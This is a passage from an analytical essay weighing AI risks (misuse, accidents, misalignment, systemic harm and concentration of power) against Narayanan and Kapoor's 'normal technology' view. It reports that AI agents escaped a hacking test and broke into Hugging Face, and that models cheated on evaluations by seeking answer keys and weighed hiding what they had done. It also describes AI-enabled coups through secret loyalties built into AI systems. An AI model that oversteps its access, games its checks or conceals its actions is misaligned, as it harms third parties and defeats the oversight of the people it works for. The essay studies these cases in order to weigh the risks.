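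That range is wide enough to change a ranking. Suppose the 2% chance of a misuse catastrophe in the earlier fictional table were the chance without AI, and that it rose in proportion to novices' success in the laboratory. A factor of 1.4 would add 8 units of expected harm, less than the 10 units from an AI takeover, while a factor of 2.6 would add 32 units and rank misuse well above takeover.

The result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison with the internet for novices using mid-2025 models, and it somewhat lowers the weight of biological misuse. But much more capable models have since been released, and participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks or so of the study. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. They also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which an attacker would have to do, and they did not test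 trained biologists, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the balance between attack and defence

The evidence on hacking is newer and suggests the opposite. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered so dangerous that it started Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million, to secure important software. Anthropic gave the model to the participating organisations. Critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had been released without disaster.

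Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and separated two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it, for example by working out the exact input that lets an outsider take control of the computer. It combined about fifteen sets of tests, most of them about exploitation, into a single index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. Some comparisons with GPT-5.5 had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and others tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

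The British government's tests suggest the same. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a significant improvement in simulated multi-step attacks. According to Epoch AI, Mythos Preview completed one of these attacks in full in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. However, the journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could do meaningful damage to well-defended systems.

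It is less clear that Mythos Preview is much better than earlier models at finding flaws. In May 2026, 21 notable organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that developers had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than the earlier tools.

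Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about hacking was about finding flaws, but the clearest advance is in exploiting them, which attackers need more than defenders do. A software company can repair a flaw without exploiting it. Exploits also help defenders somewhat, since a working one proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves engineers from investigating false alarms.

Defenders have also gained a lot. According to Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* (2026), Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and has fixed them, so attackers can never use them. But Mozilla was a partner in Project Glasswing and had the model when most attackers did not. Defenders may not do as well when both sides get a model at the same time. The same article predicts that attackers will use capabilities like Mythos's to plant ransomware, steal secrets and take control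 of critical systems. Epoch AI concludes that if such capabilities became widely available, organisations would have to repair flaws much faster to prevent a large increase in successful attacks.

Speed is also central to the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), which forecasts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. An attacker can use AI to find a flaw, exploit it and deceive employees in fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to check alerts, coordinate several teams and repair systems in constant use, and AI cannot speed up that work as easily. In the longer term, according to the report, AI may favour defenders because they can see inside their own systems and could use AI to check and repair them continuously.

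These findings are reasons to give cyber misuse more weight than Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025. If the balance now favours attackers, the condition they attached to their argument against restricting hacking tools no longer holds. They also had other objections, including that restrictions are hard to enforce. The National Academies partly agree. They think limits on access to the most advanced models could give defenders some time but will not last, and that security will depend more on resilience in the long run. One can therefore think that Narayanan and Kapoor underestimated the danger from hackers and still favour much the same defences.

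Tests of what a model can do are also only indirect evidence of marginal risk, which depends on what criminals and hostile states do with the model. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor complained of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about this. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI has caused harm, draws on news reports, so it mostly contains cases that journalists noticed. Narayanan and Kapoor asked governments to fund research on how attackers use AI, and to monitor AI's use and failures.

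## Accidents and AI agents that act against instructions

AI systems can cause harm that nobody intended. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor hold the companies that develop and deploy AI mainly responsible for preventing accidents, as with other technologies. They rely first on the market, because a company whose AI keeps making expensive mistakes loses business, and then on regulation to fill the gaps. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, new rules introduced circuit breakers that halt trading.

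Engineers in other fields have worked out many of the methods for preventing accidents or limiting their harm. A fail-safe returns a machine to a safe state when something goes wrong, a backup takes over from a broken part, and software designers can make an agent's actions reversible. AI researchers have added other methods, such as having a simpler, more reliable AI system oversee a more capable one.

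### Self-driving cars and social media

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that safety is good for business comes from self-driving cars. Waymo, which reportedly has a strong safety culture and expanded cautiously, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, had a worse record and lost its licence, and its owner decided to close it. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for lax safety, and Uber had to sell it. Tesla, which critics often accuse of testing its software on its customers, faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, though Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much these would hurt the company. They think safety partly explains why some companies did better than others.

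Four companies are a small sample, and better engineers might make a company both safer and more successful. Regulators also mattered as much as customers, since Cruise fell behind in large part because it lost its licence, so the case is better evidence for markets backed by regulators than for markets alone.

Social media companies faced much less pressure. When a self-driving car hits someone, investigators can usually trace the harm to the car, and the company's reputation suffers at once. It is harder to tell whether a video app's recommendation algorithm caused depression in a teenager who spends hours on it. People have also had over a century to develop road safety standards, and in the early decades of the car they did not hold manufacturers responsible for safety. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

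Epic's sepsis tool was closer to social media, because its failures were hard to notice. Patients can die of sepsis even under good care, so a single death doesn't show that the tool is faulty. Market pressure does least to prevent accidents of this kind, because customers cannot see them.

Competition can also make companies less careful, because a rival that takes fewer precautions might overtake them. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore treat arms races as a route to accidents. They compare these races to earlier ones among American steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories. Companies in these industries could neglect safety because other people bore the cost of accidents, and because customers and workers could not easily tell which companies were careful. They argue that such a race ends once inspections or liability make companies bear the cost themselves.

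"AI as Normal Technology" argues that there is less reason to expect a race between countries, because an accident mostly hurts the country that deployed the AI. Countries raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations, and local fears about safety turned many people against nuclear power. The argument is weaker for AI agents with internet access, which can do damage abroad as easily as at home.

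### Where an accident ends and misalignment begins

Accidents and misalignment can look alike because nobody wanted the harm in either case. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish them by whether the system did what it was built or told to do. Epic's sepsis tool is an example of an accident because it failed at its job. The robot that shoplifted paperclips was following its command, so it is an example of misalignment. In another example of misalignment, an AI agent that learned to play a boat-racing game by collecting points circled one area and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

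Narayanan and Kapoor consider the possibility that even a little-known company might lose control of an agent, which then copies itself and causes a catastrophe. This sounds like an accident because it begins with a failure of control, but they class it as misalignment. This puts some of the worst possible accidents in the category they call the most speculative. The remaining accidents are milder, so it is easier to be optimistic about them.

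### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Reuters' *OpenAI models 'go rogue'* (2026) presents the incident as a sign that even leading developers can be surprised by what their models can do.

No person told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so this was not misuse in the narrow sense. It is harder to choose between accident and misalignment. The agents pursued a good result in a way that OpenAI did not want, which is misalignment, and the test environment failed to contain them, which is an accident. The break-in would not have happened if either the agents or the environment had behaved as OpenAI intended. Bengio and colleagues' scheme classes both as malfunctions, so it does not require this choice.

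In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander focuses on the agents, calling the break-in a "textbook-perfect example" of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways. Early language models mostly learned to predict text, which in practice meant imitating people. To make agents, companies also train models on tasks such as coding and hacking and reward them for succeeding. Alexander thinks this gives agents goals based on success. He compares the result to the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and destroys the world to do so.

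Alexander also lists some mitigating facts. The test was about hacking, OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails for it, and some experts suspected that OpenAI had set up the environment badly. Other commentators argued that the agents were only doing what OpenAI had told them to do. But Alexander points out in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that the evaluation's instructions were to use "the intended method". He also quotes David Spies, who found that the evaluation rejected unintended solutions without specifying which solution was intended. An agent could guess or look for the answer key. Unlike the owner of the robot that shoplifts paperclips, who forgot to rule out theft, OpenAI had ruled out cheating in its instructions, but the grading gave the agents a reason to cheat.

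Shah and colleagues call an agent misaligned only if it knows that its developer did not intend what it is doing. When Alexander first wrote, OpenAI had not released enough information to settle whether its agents knew this. He cites a test at Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model came across an answer key. A tool for reading the model's internal activity showed it considering how to hide what it had done. This suggests that a model can knowingly break rules, but it doesn't establish what OpenAI's agents knew.

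The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris warns against concluding too much from the break-in. He suspects that some of the models involved had never had any alignment training, in which case the break-in does not show that such training fails. If he is right, the incident is better evidence about how carefully companies handle experimental models than about the models they sell.

### A normal accident or poor security

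The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued in 1984, after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, that accidents are almost inevitable in some complex technological systems. Small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and when a system's parts depend closely on one another, the trouble spreads before operators understand it. Because even flawless management could not prevent such accidents, Perrow suggested that society might redesign or abandon some technologies. He used "normal" to mean inherent in the system, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor use it to mean that AI is like earlier technologies.

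The foundation's commentary is more hopeful than Perrow's work, arguing that societies can accept some accidents and learn from them, as they did from the Morris worm. In 1988 a graduate student released a program to measure the size of the early internet, and a bug made it spread out of control. It disabled about 6,000 machines, roughly a tenth of the network. This led to the creation of the Computer Emergency Response Team, which helped organisations deal with later attacks, including deliberate ones.

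Perrow's term fits the Hugging Face break-in poorly if better management would have prevented it. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in the AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that very basic engineering practices would have prevented the break-in. Khlaaf thinks talk of autonomous models helps OpenAI avoid responsibility while making its products look powerful. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, similarly says that the way OpenAI presented the breach turned it into a "product demo".

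The choice of category may also have legal consequences. By November 2026 a Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general were investigating. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) warns that investigators who focus on the models' behaviour and neglect management's decisions may end up making OpenAI's defence for it.

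Kapoor and Narayanan take a position between the safety researchers and the security experts. They call the summer's incidents primarily a security story, and they think known methods of control, which limit what an agent can do whatever it is trying to do, would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. They expect extra money to achieve more if it is spent on control than on alignment. But they don't think old security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They want research into better methods, tools that make existing methods easy to use, and changes inside companies so that staff use them.

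Narayanan and Kapoor also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do. OpenAI would then still be liable even if it called its agents misaligned. Liability would also remove one cause of arms races. OpenAI chose the precautions, but when they failed, some of the harm fell on Hugging Face, which had no say in them. Companies neglected safety under the same conditions in the history of steamboats and mines that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

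### Is misalignment still speculative?

Alexander mocks people who dismiss an obviously approaching event as "speculative" until it happens, but Narayanan and Kapoor used the word only for catastrophic misalignment, whose true risk they thought might be zero. The break-in weakens some of the reasons they gave in 2025, but it does not refute their view, because it was not a catastrophe.

One reason "AI as Normal Technology" gave was that agents trained to maximise a single objective over a long period would be more ineffective than dangerous in open-ended, real-world settings. But OpenAI's agents were effective enough to break into a real company. Kapoor and Narayanan have since conceded that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity, because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

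Another reason was that overly literal systems would fail in less important settings first. The agents did fail in such a setting, but they harmed another company in the process, so testing protects people only if the tests are safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that misbehaviour would lead to "immediate shutdown and redesign". They were right about how OpenAI would respond but too optimistic about how quickly. OpenAI deactivated the experimental model involved, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had paused training. It later announced changes to its research infrastructure, testing and monitoring, according to Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. But the agents had been loose for almost a week before anyone caught them, according to a Reuters report that Astral Codex Ten cites.

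The break-in did not resolve the central uncertainty about catastrophe, which is whether more capable agents could gain enough power to prevent people from switching them off. *On the Loose* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that the agents did not copy themselves out of OpenAI's infrastructure. They kept running on its computers, so OpenAI could still switch them off once it knew what they were doing.

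Kapoor and Narayanan are somewhat reassured that the agents' behaviour came to light early. Alexander rejects a similar argument in a reply to the economist Tyler Cowen, writing that the first cloud of a hurricane may bring only light rain, but that doesn't make the hurricane harmless. A mild first incident helps mainly by giving people time to prepare, and the faster agents improve, the less time there is.

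How much the incident should change a ranking depends on what the reader expected beforehand. Suppose a reader accepts the fictional table used earlier and thinks such a break-in was twice as likely in a world heading for a takeover as in any other. That reader should roughly double the 0.01% chance of a takeover, which would bring it level with misuse. A reader who thought the break-in equally likely in both worlds should leave the figure unchanged.

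### Whether accidents now outrank misuse

There have been other cases like the break-in. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes several incidents in which AI models broke through their limits and acted against real systems without specific authorisation. These incidents make it harder to treat harm that nobody directed as a remote possibility, whether one calls it accident or misalignment.

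The same incidents also suggest that misuse is more dangerous than it seemed, because criminals could direct agents to do what OpenAI's agents did without being told to. Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice president quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, finds this prospect more troubling than the break-in itself. Malicious users could design a group of agents for attacks and give them advantages that OpenAI's agents lacked. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that many other models could have done the same. One is Kimi K3, a free and open Chinese model whose developer cannot stop anyone from using it for cyberattacks.

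In the fictional table, the chance of a catastrophic accident would have to rise from 1% to 4% to bring accidents level with misuse, if the chance of misuse stayed the same. An incident that raises both chances may leave the order unchanged.

The normal technology view also gives a reason to expect misuse to grow faster than many accidents. In a May 2026 essay on government intervention, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that their argument about jobs depends on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse does not. A hospital may take years to let AI make important decisions, which delays any accidents those decisions could cause, while an attacker can start using a new model at once.

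But slow adoption did not prevent OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face either, because they did so from inside a laboratory. Developers also have their most capable models before criminals do, though Schneier on Security puts the American companies' lead at only a few months. An accident during testing can therefore happen before criminals are able to misuse models that capable.

Governments have more influence over the company behind such an accident than over a criminal. They can fine OpenAI, inspect its test environments and make it compensate victims, and it can also lose customers. A foreign ransomware gang has no licence for a government to revoke and will not report its own attacks. If liability and regulation work as Narayanan and Kapoor hope, accidents should become less of a danger relative to misuse, but this reason for ranking accidents lower disappears if companies can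 keep leaving others to pay for their mistakes.

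## Slow social harms and concentration of power

Companies can harm other people even when nothing has gone wrong, as with the translators who lost work to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor list eleven such systemic harms in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay. The economic harms are heavy job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions and greater inequality. A polluted information ecosystem, a declining free press and a loss of social trust affect what people know and whom they believe. The political harms are concentration of power, mass surveillance, democratic backsliding and support for authoritarian rule. The eleventh is entrenched bias and discrimination.

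Narayanan and Kapoor rank these systemic harms above the catastrophic risks because AI amplifies existing instabilities as people and organisations pursue their own interests. This is mainly an argument about likelihood. A catastrophic attack requires an attacker with unusual aims and enough skill, and an AI takeover requires a system that nobody can stop. Systemic harms require only motives that already exist in every country, such as employers' desire to cut costs and politicians' desire to stay in office.

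### How ordinary decisions add up

Hiring software is a good example. In "What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan", an episode of the podcast *Capitalisn't*, Narayanan describes companies that sold automated video interviews to HR departments. Applicants uploaded a 30-second video, and the sellers claimed their software could judge personality and suitability from body language and facial expressions. Narayanan knew of no way this could work and called the software "an elaborate random-number generator". Employers bought it anyway because it gave them a seemingly objective way to cut a thousand applications to about twenty. They used it for jobs such as customer service, never for highly paid ones. The software let them continue an already bad hiring process more cheaply.

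Bad hiring software is a local problem when one employer uses it, but the harm grows as more employers adopt it. Suppose ten employers each reject four in five applicants more or less at random. If they decide independently, someone who applies to all ten has about an 11% chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten use the same software, and it always gives that person the same score, the chance rises to 80%. Each employer still rejects the same share of applicants, and an auditor who examined only one of them would find nothing new.

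Systemic harm therefore develops as AI spreads through the economy. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that this takes decades, legislators have decades to respond. But slow harm is easy to neglect, because it has no clear starting date and often can't be ended by withdrawing a single product. Regulators were slow to act on social media, so governments may not use the time they have to address AI.

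Narayanan and Kapoor use the Industrial Revolution as their precedent. It brought rapid mass urbanisation, with harsh working conditions, exploitation and inequality, and prompted the rise of socialism and Marxism. Most of this harm came from mills that worked properly and were run for profit, rather than from broken machines or criminals who misused them. Much of the relief, such as limits on working hours, came from legislation rather than better machines.

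The Industrial Revolution supports the claim that a useful technology can do great social harm while working properly. It is weaker evidence that such harm outweighs misuse. Terrorists could do little with a power loom, but they may be able to do a lot with an AI model that finds and exploits software flaws. Comparing AI with a technology that was of little use to attackers makes misuse look like a small risk.

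The social effects of AI are also hard to predict. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind AI 2027, who tried in 2021 to describe the world of 2026. His predictions about the technology proved "eerily accurate", but he later conceded that those about its effects on society were mostly wrong. This uncertainty is a reason to prepare for many kinds of harm, and it makes it harder to be confident that systemic harm will be the largest kind. The history of technology suggests that AI will cause some serious social harm, but it doesn't show what kind of harm or how much to expect.

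### Attackers and "the current path of capitalism"

Narayanan and Kapoor compare their priorities with a distinction drawn by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes two ways AI could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative catastrophe builds up through smaller disruptions that weaken society's ability to recover, until an event triggers an irreversible collapse. Climate change is similar, since each emission of greenhouse gas does little harm by itself.

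The accumulative path depends on problems in different parts of society making one another worse. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, the government responds with more surveillance, and democratic institutions grow weaker each time. Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and misinformation have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. A society with more trust and less poverty might have recovered from the blackout, but in this scenario markets collapse, riots break out, and governments are too busy with their own crises to coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

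Narayanan and Kapoor say the shift they recommend, from catastrophic to systemic risks, roughly matches a shift from decisive to accumulative risk. But they object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers, "whereas our concern is simply about the current path of capitalism". Unlike Kasirzadeh, they also think the resulting harms, though extremely serious, are unlikely to be existential.

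"AI as Normal Technology" objects to a theory of slow social harm close to its own because of the role that theory gives to deliberate attackers. This is the strongest evidence in the essay against the claim that it ranks misuse first, since someone who thought deliberate attacks were the greatest danger would have had little reason to object. The essay's sentence about people using AI for their own ends can be read either way because it names terrorists and profit-seeking companies together, but the objection separates the two.

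The passage is limited evidence because Narayanan and Kapoor are explaining what worries them about systemic risk, without claiming that cyberattacks are a small problem. Their recommendation also depends on AI being normal technology. And someone who defines "misuse" broadly could answer that the path of capitalism consists largely of misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor's description of Kasirzadeh's view fits the 2040 scenario better than the theory behind it. In the scenario, attackers cause the blackout, develop pathogens and break into household devices. But the definition of accumulative risk requires only a triggering event, which could equally be a financial crash or a faulty software update. Even in the scenario, mass unemployment and extreme inequality arise without attackers. The two accounts are therefore closer than Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, and differ mainly on how bad things could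 get.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue for their more hopeful view in detail, but the Industrial Revolution fits it, since industrial societies suffered badly and recovered. The world economy also recovered from the pandemic, so Kasirzadeh's example shows that disruption can spread quickly but doesn't show that it can be permanent.

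If slow harms cannot end civilisation, they come first mainly because they are so likely, and a reader who cares mostly about extinction would rank them low. If they can, as Kasirzadeh argues, that reader might rank them first too.

### Narayanan on profits, costs and democracy

In the Capitalisn't interview, Narayanan describes his worries about capitalism and quotes a remark he attributes to the writer Ted Chiang, that fears about new technologies are often really fears about capitalism. He and Kapoor repeatedly found that companies keep the profits from AI while other people deal with the problems it causes. When companies released chatbots, for example, teachers had to change their tests and curricula within a year or even a few months.

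Narayanan thinks self-driving cars should arrive sooner, because they could save about a million lives a year, but that other uses of AI should come later. He takes some comfort from existing rules. In the United States, a medical device needs official approval whether or not it uses AI, and patients can sue careless doctors. Partly because of these rules, most doctors who use AI use it for fairly safe tasks such as transcribing dictated notes.

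One of the hosts, the economist Luigi Zingales, objected that some people in Silicon Valley want to abolish these rules. Anyone who wants powerful AI as soon as possible may treat the claim that regulation slows AI down as a reason to oppose regulation. Narayanan replied that he often wants more regulation and doubts the deregulators are close to succeeding. If they did succeed, he said, it would be less an AI problem than "a democracy problem".

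That answer resembles his and Kapoor's argument that chatbots do not make bioterrorism an AI risk. But it fits poorly with their ranking, because they list democratic backsliding among AI's systemic risks. AI may also contribute to that backsliding if it makes companies rich enough to weaken the laws that restrain them.

After the interview, Zingales and his co-host, the journalist Bethany McLean, agreed that comparing AI to electricity may give false comfort. McLean suspected that AI was entering institutions in ways too subtle for the usual safeguards to catch. If they are right, Narayanan is too optimistic about how slowly AI will spread and how well institutions will cope. But faster spread and weaker institutional responses would increase systemic harm, so a critic of his optimism can still agree with his order of priorities.

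### The several roles of concentrated power

Concentration of power is one of the eleven systemic harms, but Narayanan and Kapoor also treat it as a cause of other harms. It could turn an accident into a catastrophe, as in their hypothetical case of a company whose AI agent controls almost every consumer device. They also see it as the main drawback of nonproliferation, which reduces competition. Spreading power more widely could therefore both reduce inequality and limit the damage from accidents.

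A few companies already dominate the industry. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia accounted for 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

Such dominance can arise without anyone planning it. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) reports that even Amodei, whose company has gained from the trend, is uneasy about the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the AI industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes one way a leading company stays ahead. More data improves its models, better models attract more users, and those users supply more data. Other businesses then build their products on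 these models and come to depend on the few companies that can afford to train them. Grey and Segerie think this concentration will be nearly impossible to reverse once established.

Concentration of power also affects what people can find out about AI's harms. Narayanan told Capitalisn't that academic researchers depend on technology companies for data and computing power, and that people in computer science assume every professor has ties to the industry. He wants at least some experts to take no money from these companies. Without such experts, a company whose products are doing slow harm would have a lot of influence over whether anyone measures that harm.

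### Resilience or nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor's first argument against nonproliferation is that governments cannot enforce it for long. Many organisations have published their code, data and training methods. Training a leading model is expensive, but the cost is insignificant to a rich state and keeps falling as algorithms improve and hardware gets cheaper. Governments would need unprecedented international cooperation to restrict AI, and ever harsher surveillance as training became cheaper.

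Some recent writing on cybersecurity supports this. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) discusses a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, and infers that the agencies no longer think anyone can keep malicious actors from getting AI's powerful hacking abilities. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one company's model controls a capability at all, or only determines who can use it easily and who has to look elsewhere.

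However, if one company makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, a government with influence over that company can slow down that government's rivals, even if much research is public. It is hard to maintain both that a handful of companies control AI and that nobody can restrict it. A more defensible claim is that restrictions can delay the spread of a capability but cannot prevent it.

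Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that restrictions do harm even while they work. They reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models, so a flaw in one model exposes all the products built on it. In the 2000s, for example, computer worms spread widely by targeting Microsoft Windows, which most computers ran. Restrictions also hinder safety research, because it requires deep access to leading models and only the employees of a few companies have that access.

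A further premise is that relying on AI staying scarce leaves a country badly prepared for when it no longer is, which could happen if someone steals a model's weights or a hostile state trains its own model. The effort to keep AI scarce also draws attention away from defences that would still work after that. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) applies this argument to the reaction to Claude Mythos, warning that export controls and restricted releases may concentrate power in a few companies and American agencies while diverting money and political attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

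Resilience, by contrast, helps against harm from any source. Most of the measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose, such as early warning systems and whistleblower protections, would help whether or not superintelligence is possible. Elsewhere in the essay, they suggest strengthening social safety nets and taxing AI companies to pay for journalism and the arts.

Only one group of the resilience measures Narayanan and Kapoor propose could backfire if superintelligence is possible. It consists of making AI widely available for defence, dividing oversight among several regulators, and promoting competition, including through open-weight models. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course.

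Wide access also helps attackers. A hostile state could train its own model anyway, but a ransomware gang probably couldn't, and it can easily download someone else's. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) favours openness where the risks are manageable, but warns that even well-intentioned openness can undermine safety if nobody can monitor misuse and respond to it.

After Anthropic announced Mythos, many people feared that an open-weight model with similar abilities would arrive before organisations had repaired their systems. *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that responding to this fear with one broad policy, despite many unknowns, could leave defenders less prepared. That may be so, but timing is still a problem for resilience, because attackers can adopt a new model faster than a hospital can modernise its computers.

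Changing course later is also hard. Although a government can repeal a licensing law, nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Concentration of power may be just as hard to undo, if Grey and Segerie are right. A government that waits to see which danger is greater may therefore be unable to do much about either by then.

Open models may also spread power less than their supporters hope. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter defending open-weight models as a way to encourage competition and give Americans more control over the technology they use. But anyone who downloads a large model still needs powerful computers to run it. Microsoft, one of the three companies that control most of this computing capacity, can profit from open models by renting out the machines.

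In the earlier fictional table, systemic harm had an expected harm of 90 units and a misuse catastrophe had 20. Suppose open models would reduce systemic harm by a fifth, or 18 units. Releasing them would then be worthwhile if the chance of a misuse catastrophe rose from 2% to less than 3.8%. People who thought misuse was the greatest danger would probably not take that risk, unless they expected open models to help defenders more than attackers. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor expected this for hacking, so their support for open models is only modest evidence that they rank misuse lower. They have since become less sure that AI favours defenders, which weakens the case for releasing the models most useful to hackers.

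Kasirzadeh would combine the two approaches. A central authority would oversee the development of the most advanced AI, much as international bodies try to limit nuclear weapons. A network of other bodies would monitor particular sectors and share data, as financial regulators do, to notice when small problems are adding up. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the network but would object that the central authority concentrates power and so worsens the harm they fear most.

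### Seizing power and drifting into it

Whether concentration of power is a form of misuse depends partly on whether anyone intends it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) distinguishes two ways AI companies could gain power over elected governments. In one, a small group uses advanced AI to stage a coup. In the other, a government comes to depend on a company's AI for its most important operations, and the company gains power that nobody set out to give it.

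Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines deliberate seizures of power. Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials willing to obey, and their refusal has often stopped people from seizing power. AI systems loyal to one leader could remove this check by replacing those people. The head of an AI company might also build a secret loyalty into its AI systems and order each generation to pass it on to the next, until the army deployed robots that had it. Or a few people might keep the best AI for planning and hacking to themselves. A few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

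Forethought takes superintelligence seriously, but some of its remedies resemble Narayanan and Kapoor's. It wants AI companies to share their most capable systems with several independent parties, and armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. It also advises governments against centralising AI development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. So people can expect extremely powerful AI without wanting a single authority to control it.

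A country can become economically dominant without holding others back. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that if growth keeps accelerating, a small lead becomes proportionally larger even when everyone is on the same path. Suppose country A is a year ahead of country B. If both economies double every year, A's stays twice as large as B's. Now suppose each economy doubles once in its first year of growth, twice in its second and three times in its third. A's economy is then twice the size of B's after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. Narayanan and Kapoor expect much more gradual growth, so they have less reason to fear this kind of dominance than the kind that companies already have.

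Many real cases fall between a plot and an accident. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) notes that democracies today erode more often through elected leaders gradually expanding their powers than through classic coups. A president might replace civil servants with obedient AI and then use it to monitor opponents, with a legal justification for each step. The president means to gain power but may never have planned to end democracy.

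Researchers classify these cases differently. Grey and Segerie define misuse as intentional harm, whether by individuals, companies or governments, and systemic risks as threats that no single actor intended. They put concentration of power under systemic risks. This classification fits a company that grows because its products are popular, but not a government that buys face-recognition software to control its citizens. Grey and Segerie answer that market forces drive the wider process. Governments pay for surveillance, and the suppliers improve their software and sell it to other countries. Nobody plans the worldwide result of these deliberate purchases.

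Forethought treats a coup as something that particular people do on purpose, and its remedies include rules against "AI misuse". But a coup by the head of an AI company doesn't fit the narrow sense of misuse, which assumes that the developer is innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor's Knight First Amendment Institute essay doesn't discuss such coups, and they don't obviously fit any of the risks it covers. The essay lists authoritarianism among the systemic risks, but it describes these as less than catastrophic, and a coup in a country with nuclear weapons could easily be catastrophic.

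How risks are categorized can decide which one ranks first. If the fictional table also included a 2% chance of a coup that would do 5,000 units of harm, the coup would add 100 units of expected harm. If 30 of the 90 units of systemic harm also came from unplanned concentration of power, the expected harms would be as follows.

| How the categories are drawn | Misuse | Systemic harm | Concentration of power | Greatest risk |
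|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coups count as misuse | 120 | 90 | Not separate | Misuse |
| All concentration of power counts as systemic | 20 | 190 | Not separate | Systemic harm |
| Concentration of power has its own category | 20 | 60 | 130 | Concentration of power |

The first row follows Forethought's language, and the second follows Grey and Segerie. The third follows *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which discusses military coups and runaway economic leads together as "power-concentrating mechanisms". Every row covers the same dangers, so three people could accept the same figures and still each name a different risk as the greatest.

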